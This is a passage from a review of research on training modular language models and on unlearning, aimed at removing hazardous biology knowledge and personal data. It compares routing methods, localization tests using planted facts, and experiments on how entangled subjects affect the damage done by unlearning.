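EMO changes the routing rule so that all the tokens in a document must use experts from the same pool. To choose the pool, it averages the router's scores for each expert over the document's tokens and takes the experts with the highest averages. A document usually has one subject, so experts that are often pooled together come to specialize in the same subjects, without subject labels. The penalty for uneven use of experts could undo this by spreading each document over many experts, so Wang and colleagues calculated it over many documents at a time.

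Researchers trained a mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion parameters, using 1 billion for each token, on a trillion tokens. Its tokens grouped by subject, such as health or US politics. When the researchers kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a test subject, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. With an eighth of the experts, it fell by about 3 points, compared with 15 in the ordinary model. The complete model was roughly as good as the ordinary one, but slightly worse at grade-school mathematics. Better ways of choosing experts did not prevent the ordinary model's large losses, so the difference came from training.

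These tests measure which experts are enough to answer questions on a subject, but our developer needs to know how well the model can still answer them without those experts. A quarter of the experts may be enough to answer medical questions, while the other three quarters can also answer many of them. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off biomedical experts to limit misuse, but they did not test this.

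### Large models and later training

GRAM and SGTM require the developer to choose the restricted subjects before training starts. Roland and colleagues expect that using GRAM in production would take significant effort, and they have not tested it at the scale of the leading models. They also do not know how it interacts with post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant and could strengthen or weaken the separation.

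In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to get around the first problem by moving knowledge within three already trained mixture-of-experts models. Their method, REX, copies the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does. During further training, hazardous text updates only the copies, and general text updates only the original experts, with the copies switched off. Because the original experts are no longer trained on hazardous text, they gradually lose the hazardous knowledge. The researchers then delete the copies.

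In the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the copies lowered accuracy on the hazardous biology questions in WMDP by 48.4 percentage points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points. Some hazardous knowledge remained in the original experts and in parts that the method never changes, such as the attention heads, so the researchers also applied a light version of RMU. The overall MMLU score could hide worse performance on its virology questions, where the early version of RMU did harm.

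After post-training on 250 million tokens, the REX model's accuracy on the hazardous questions rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the accuracy of a model treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But REX reattaches the copied experts during post-training and then deletes them, so they can absorb some of the hazardous knowledge that returns. The result suggests that a developer can keep the parts separate during post-training, but it is weaker evidence about how much hazardous knowledge someone could restore with only the public version.

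### Modular networks or separable subjects

These methods may work because training can make a network modular, or because the researchers chose subjects that were easy to separate. The handwritten-digit results support the first explanation, since the digits' representations overlapped after ordinary training but were in different halves after routing. The mixture-of-experts results also support it. EMO and the ordinary model had the same architecture and training data, but only EMO developed groups of experts that could handle a subject mostly by themselves. Some entanglement in ordinary networks therefore comes from how people train them.

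However, a removable part mainly holds what its subject does not share with the rest of the data. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that assigns each source document its own random selection from a pool of extra neurons. Switching off one article's neurons erased most facts that appeared only in that article, but facts that several articles shared survived. A virology module would likewise hold details about particular viruses, while the core would keep the cell biology that virology shares with medicine. That division is mostly right for our developer, but the model could still use the shared knowledge to infer some of what was removed, as it could after filtering.

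These modules are also not encapsulated in Fodor's sense. GRAM's virology module reads whatever the core has written to the residual stream, and it depends on the core for English and general biology. DEMix's poor results suggest that a small module could not learn all of that alone. Successful routing produces specialized modules that a developer can remove but that rely on a shared core.

Routing is hardest when an unwanted subject and a wanted one depend on the same skill. The restricted subjects in GRAM were only 1% of the data and quite different from one another. The closest thing to a test on related subjects is SGTM's 38% shortfall in medicine, chemistry and earth science. Roland and colleagues write that when capabilities overlap substantially, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method". Cloud and colleagues likewise say that removing a capability may necessarily harm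 others entangled with it, and claim only that routing could make the trade-off more favorable. To find out how much of the damage comes from overlap, researchers have to vary the overlap while keeping the subjects the same. Wybitul and colleagues did this by applying SGTM during only some of the training steps.

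## Experiments that set location or overlap in advance

Most studies of where a network stores its knowledge have no known correct location to check their results against. Suppose a developer wants to test a method for finding virology neurons. They could run another method and count how often the two agree, but both might simply favor very active neurons, and would then agree even if the facts about viruses were stored elsewhere. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a comparison is circular, because it measures whether the methods agree and not whether either is right.

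Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, searched two language models for "concept vectors", sets of weights that seem to encode one concept, judging by the words they promote. Unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, so if the vectors contain the knowledge, it survived. To test whether they do, the researchers ablated them, and the models lost the associated knowledge. This is useful independent evidence, but an ablation can also cause this loss by breaking something the model needs to retrieve the knowledge.

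A researcher can avoid the circularity by choosing the location before the model learns the fact. For *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after their models' training data ended. For each sentence, they trained only a small, randomly chosen set of weights to memorize it. They then checked how many of those weights each of five localization methods could find.

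They also tried the five methods on passages that models had memorized in ordinary training, where nobody knows the true location. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, switching off the 0.5% of neurons picked by the best method made the model forget 57.7% of the target passage's tokens on average, but also damaged its recall of other memorized passages. Both tests ranked the five methods in the same order, which is some evidence that planted facts are a fair test of localization methods.

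### Unlearning in the right and wrong places

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, planted facts in known weights to test whether knowing a fact's location helps to remove it. They used two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the TOFU benchmark, which consists of questions about invented authors. They first trained each model on 90% of the questions, adjusting all its weights. Then they taught it the other 10%, the forget set, while changing only the output weights of a random tenth of the MLP neurons. Finally, they tried to make it unlearn the forget set by changing either those same weights or the output weights of a different random tenth of the neurons.

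The true location gave no detectable advantage over the wrong one. The researchers scored each attempt by the area under a curve of retained knowledge against forgetting, where a larger area means a better trade-off. With NPO on the Llama model, the area was 0.619 in the true location and 0.625 in the wrong one. They tested four unlearning objectives on both models and found no statistically significant difference (every p-value was above 0.3). Three published methods for choosing which weights to change also did no better than choosing at random.

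A possible explanation lies in the form of an MLP layer's output, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ its output weights. Suppose that learning a fact added d to v₁, and that neurons 1 and 2 are equally active on prompts about the fact. Subtracting d from either v₁ or v₂ then restores the old output on those prompts. Changing v₂ also affects other prompts that activate neuron 2, but training can limit the harm by spreading the correction over thousands of neurons. Lee and colleagues found that such compensation is possible in practice. They trained weights in the wrong location to reproduce the MLP outputs of the model that had never seen the forget set, and the match was about as good as when they used the true location. Hase and colleagues had similarly found that edits can succeed in layers where tracing does not place the fact.

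But if training corrects v₂, the d in v₁ remains. Further training that undid the correction would bring the fact back, whereas a model that had lost the d would have to relearn it. Lee and colleagues measured only the immediate trade-off between forgetting and retention and did not retrain the models, so their result doesn't show whether the right location makes forgetting last longer.

### Facts that nobody planted

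In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found that location does matter. They studied facts that three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters had learned in ordinary training, including which sport each of 1,567 athletes plays. Earlier research suggested that MLPs in such a model's early layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the residual stream, and that later components extract it to produce the answer.

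To find the lookup stage, the researchers trained probes to predict the sport from the activations after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose steeply in layers 2 to 7 of one model and 2 to 8 of the others, so they chose to intervene on the MLPs in those layers. Causal tracing and attribution patching, which are methods for finding components that affect the final answer, mostly selected later layers. The table shows the results of trying to make a model forget which athletes play basketball. The first two columns of figures give its accuracy on those athletes after unlearning, so lower is better.

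| Weights that unlearning could change | Original prompt | Multiple-choice questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| The whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

After unlearning guided by attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport in the format used for unlearning, but usually picked it from a list. Unlearning presumably blocked one way of extracting the sport and left the stored fact intact.

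The researchers also edited the models to give the wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes, then retrained them on the correct sports of half of those athletes. This restored up to 63% of the forgotten information about the other half when the researchers had used causal tracing to choose what to edit, but only about 20% when they had edited the lookup MLPs.

These results are better evidence that a bad choice of location does harm than that a good one helps. Changing the whole model worked nearly as well as changing the lookup MLPs on the multiple-choice questions. In the retraining test, changing the whole model and changing randomly chosen components were both competitive. Guo and colleagues also report that probes detected the least trace of the old sports after changes to the lookup MLPs, but that comparison is partly circular because they had used probes to choose those MLPs.

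The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Guo and colleagues also found that the choice of location made little difference on prompts in the original format. They found differences only with new question formats and after retraining, which Lee and colleagues didn't test. The studies also compared different kinds of locations. Lee and colleagues used random sets of neurons from all over the model, which have no distinct roles. Guo and colleagues compared the lookup and extraction stages, which do different jobs, and changing the later extraction stage leaves lookup working.

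### Personal data in known weights

Boglioni and colleagues combined planted facts with a test of recovery. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 7.7 billion tokens. About 3.4 billion of these tokens described 1,200 invented people or asked questions about them, and the rest were ordinary text. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group a random, non-overlapping 5% of the weights, excluding the embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers. Text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights.

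This training hardly affected the models' scores on general benchmarks. The researchers tested four kinds of personal data: email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers. For each kind, they chose 200 people whose details the model had memorized, half from the three groups to forget and half from the three groups to keep.

To measure whether an unlearning method changes the right weights, the researchers scored every weight, for example by how far the method moved it or how much of the change from planting the method reversed. Localization precision is the probability that a random weight from the true location scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere. This is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for a method that changes weights without regard to location. For each method, the researchers used the type of score that suited it best.

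They tested three existing methods. SimNPO is a variant of NPO, AlphaEdit is the editing method that protects directions used by old facts, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to change. For comparison, they built an "oracle" that can change only the weights where the unwanted data was planted. It uses plain gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model.

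| Method | Forgotten answers still reproduced | Retained answers still reproduced | Change in MMLU score | Localization precision (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.2 | 0.915 |

SimNPO removed most of the addresses and kept everything it was supposed to keep, but the weights it changed were almost unrelated to where the addresses were stored. Its precision stayed between 0.512 and 0.516 for all four kinds of data in both models. In the larger model, it also lowered the MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, while the oracle never lowered it by more than 1.5. The oracle's precision is high by design, since it could change only the weights where the addresses were stored.

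To test recovery, the researchers trained each model again on other people's details, then prompted it 200 times for each of the 100 people it was meant to have forgotten. They counted a person as leaked if the right answer appeared even once. Email addresses leaked for many people after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, for fewer after SimNPO and for the fewest after the oracle. But for phone and license numbers, SimNPO prevented recovery as well as the oracle did, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. SimNPO and the oracle also tended to leak the same people's details, so some details may be hard to remove by any method.

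Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. This is plausible, but they tested recovery without comparing the right location with a wrong one. The oracle differs from SimNPO in its objective and in how many weights it may change, as well as in knowing the location. To isolate the effect of location, one would have to run the same gradient ascent on an equally large set of random weights. Lee and colleagues did compare the right location with a wrong one, but they didn't test recovery.

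The precision test also puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage. The planted data occupies individual weights scattered at random across nearly every matrix. AlphaEdit changes almost every entry of the matrices it edits, so it had little chance of scoring much above 0.5. It might do better on knowledge that occupies whole neurons or layers. The models memorized data planted in whole neurons and attention heads about equally well, but the researchers used scattered weights in all the later experiments.

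### Whether natural knowledge resembles planted facts

The personal data in *LACUNA* is localized because the researchers forced it to be. The experiment suggests that precision helps when knowledge is stored in known weights, but it can't show that an ordinary model stores its knowledge of virology that way. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that storage in ordinary models may not be very localized.

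In the same experiment, models memorized much less when each group had 5% of the weights than when training could change all of them, and with 1% or 2% they memorized too little to be useful. Unrestricted training therefore probably uses more of the network than the experiment allowed. This is weak evidence, because a model might spread data over many weights even if fewer would be enough.

How well memorized text can be removed also depends on the type of text. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on children's stories and made them memorize 100 items by repeating each one 128 times. The items were ordinary stories in one version and included strings of random tokens in the other. They then looked for the neurons responsible for the memorization and switched them off. One localization method was highly effective at removing the random strings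 but much less effective at removing the ordinary stories. Removing the ordinary stories also worsened the model's predictions of new stories more than removing the random strings did.

They suggest that a model memorizes natural text partly with the features it uses to process language, and they proved for a simplified linear network that gradient descent does not find the solution that keeps memorization separate from those features. The same features are of little use for memorizing a random string. License numbers are much like random strings, and even an email address has few connections to anything else the model has learned. Facts about viral replication have many such connections, so they are probably harder to remove than the data in *LACUNA*, even for someone who knows which weights store them.

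Another of their experiments shows that knowing where something is stored may not be enough to remove it without other damage. Ghosal and colleagues let repeated stories change only certain neurons and all other text change only the rest, much like gradient routing. Deleting the neurons for repeated stories still made the model worse at new stories, and the damage grew as training went on. The other neurons had always run alongside the deleted ones and come to depend on them. SGTM guards against this by sometimes training the rest of the network without the removable part.

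### Changing how much two subjects overlap

When unlearning one subject damages another that shares its representations, the sharing may be the cause, or the two subjects may be hard to handle for some other reason. Earlier experiments changed the data or the unlearning method and kept the model the same. For example, *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) adds a term to the unlearning method NPO that pushes the features of the forget set away from those of the retain set. Entanglement fell, but the new term also changed how the model unlearned, so any benefit could come from the lower entanglement or from the change in method.

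Some evidence already suggested that the effects of unlearning depend on the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that the same twelve unlearning updates had effects several times larger on Zephyr than on any other model tested. But models differ in too many ways for this comparison to identify the cause.

Wybitul and colleagues therefore kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied the model. They trained six models with the same architecture on Wikipedia, using SGTM to separate biology from everything else for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. They did not delete the biology part after training, and they gave the unlearning methods no information about it.

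To check that the models differed, the researchers took 1,024 passages from each domain and averaged the last layer's activations over each passage. This gave a cloud of points for biology, another for the neighboring subjects (medicine, chemistry and earth science) and a third for everything else. By all three measures of distance between clouds, biology moved further from the other two as the share of SGTM steps grew. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fall into a more entangled group and a less entangled one.

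The neighboring subjects and the remaining text served as a control pair. SGTM treats them alike, so the distance between them should not have changed. It grew, but only a quarter to a third as much as the distance between biology and the remaining text. The researchers suspect that absorption caused this growth, because medical articles contain some unlabelled biology, which SGTM would partly separate too.

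They then made every model unlearn biology with three methods. The first is a form of gradient ascent that concentrates on the tokens the model predicts most confidently. The second, weight divergence regularization, trains the model on the retain set while pushing its weights as far as possible from their starting values. The third is RMU. To compare the models at equal forgetting, they examined each one when its loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5.

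At that point, gradient ascent and RMU had each done about a quarter as much damage to retained knowledge in the least entangled models as in the ordinary model. Weight divergence did only 1.3 times as much damage to the ordinary model as to the least entangled ones, and the models' error ranges overlapped, so that result is weak by itself. RMU did very little damage to any of the models, so its fourfold difference is between two small numbers.

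For our developer, the damage to medicine matters more. None of the methods trained on the neighboring subjects, so nothing protected them. With gradient ascent, the damage to these subjects was again about four times lower in the less entangled models. With weight divergence, the models ranked in the expected order, but their margins of error overlapped. With RMU, there was no clear order. Less entanglement seems to help with related subjects as well, but the effect is clear with only one of the three methods.

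### What else the training changed

The design rules out the data and the unlearning method as explanations, but Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the training may have altered properties of the models other than entanglement.

With RMU, the model that had 20% SGTM training did about as well as the least entangled models, even though it was in the more entangled group by all three measures. This could be chance, since the researchers trained only one model at each level and repeated only the unlearning. Biology may also already have been more separate in the three layers near the middle where RMU changes weights. The measures could have missed this because they used the last of the 16 layers.

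SGTM also concentrates biology in a small part of each layer, so the less entangled models probably stored it more locally too. Unlearning might do less damage in these models because the two subjects share less, or because the weights it needs to change are in fewer places. The experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that location matters little for the immediate trade-off, which favors the first explanation, but they planted their facts differently.

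The rule that trains the rest of the network without the biology part could itself have an effect, because a model trained to work without those neurons should tolerate damage to them however its representations are arranged. The models also started with different amounts of biology knowledge, since full SGTM training leaves a model with much less of it. The researchers measured each model against its own starting loss, but a rise of 0.4 may not mean the same thing for a model that started with less knowledge. This could have made the benefit look larger or smaller than it is.

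Training another model could distinguish between some of these explanations. The training would follow the same SGTM rules but route a random selection of articles to the special neurons instead of the biology articles, so biology would stay entangled with everything else. If unlearning biology did as much damage in that model as in the ordinary one, the benefit of SGTM would have to come from separating biology rather than from the procedure in general.
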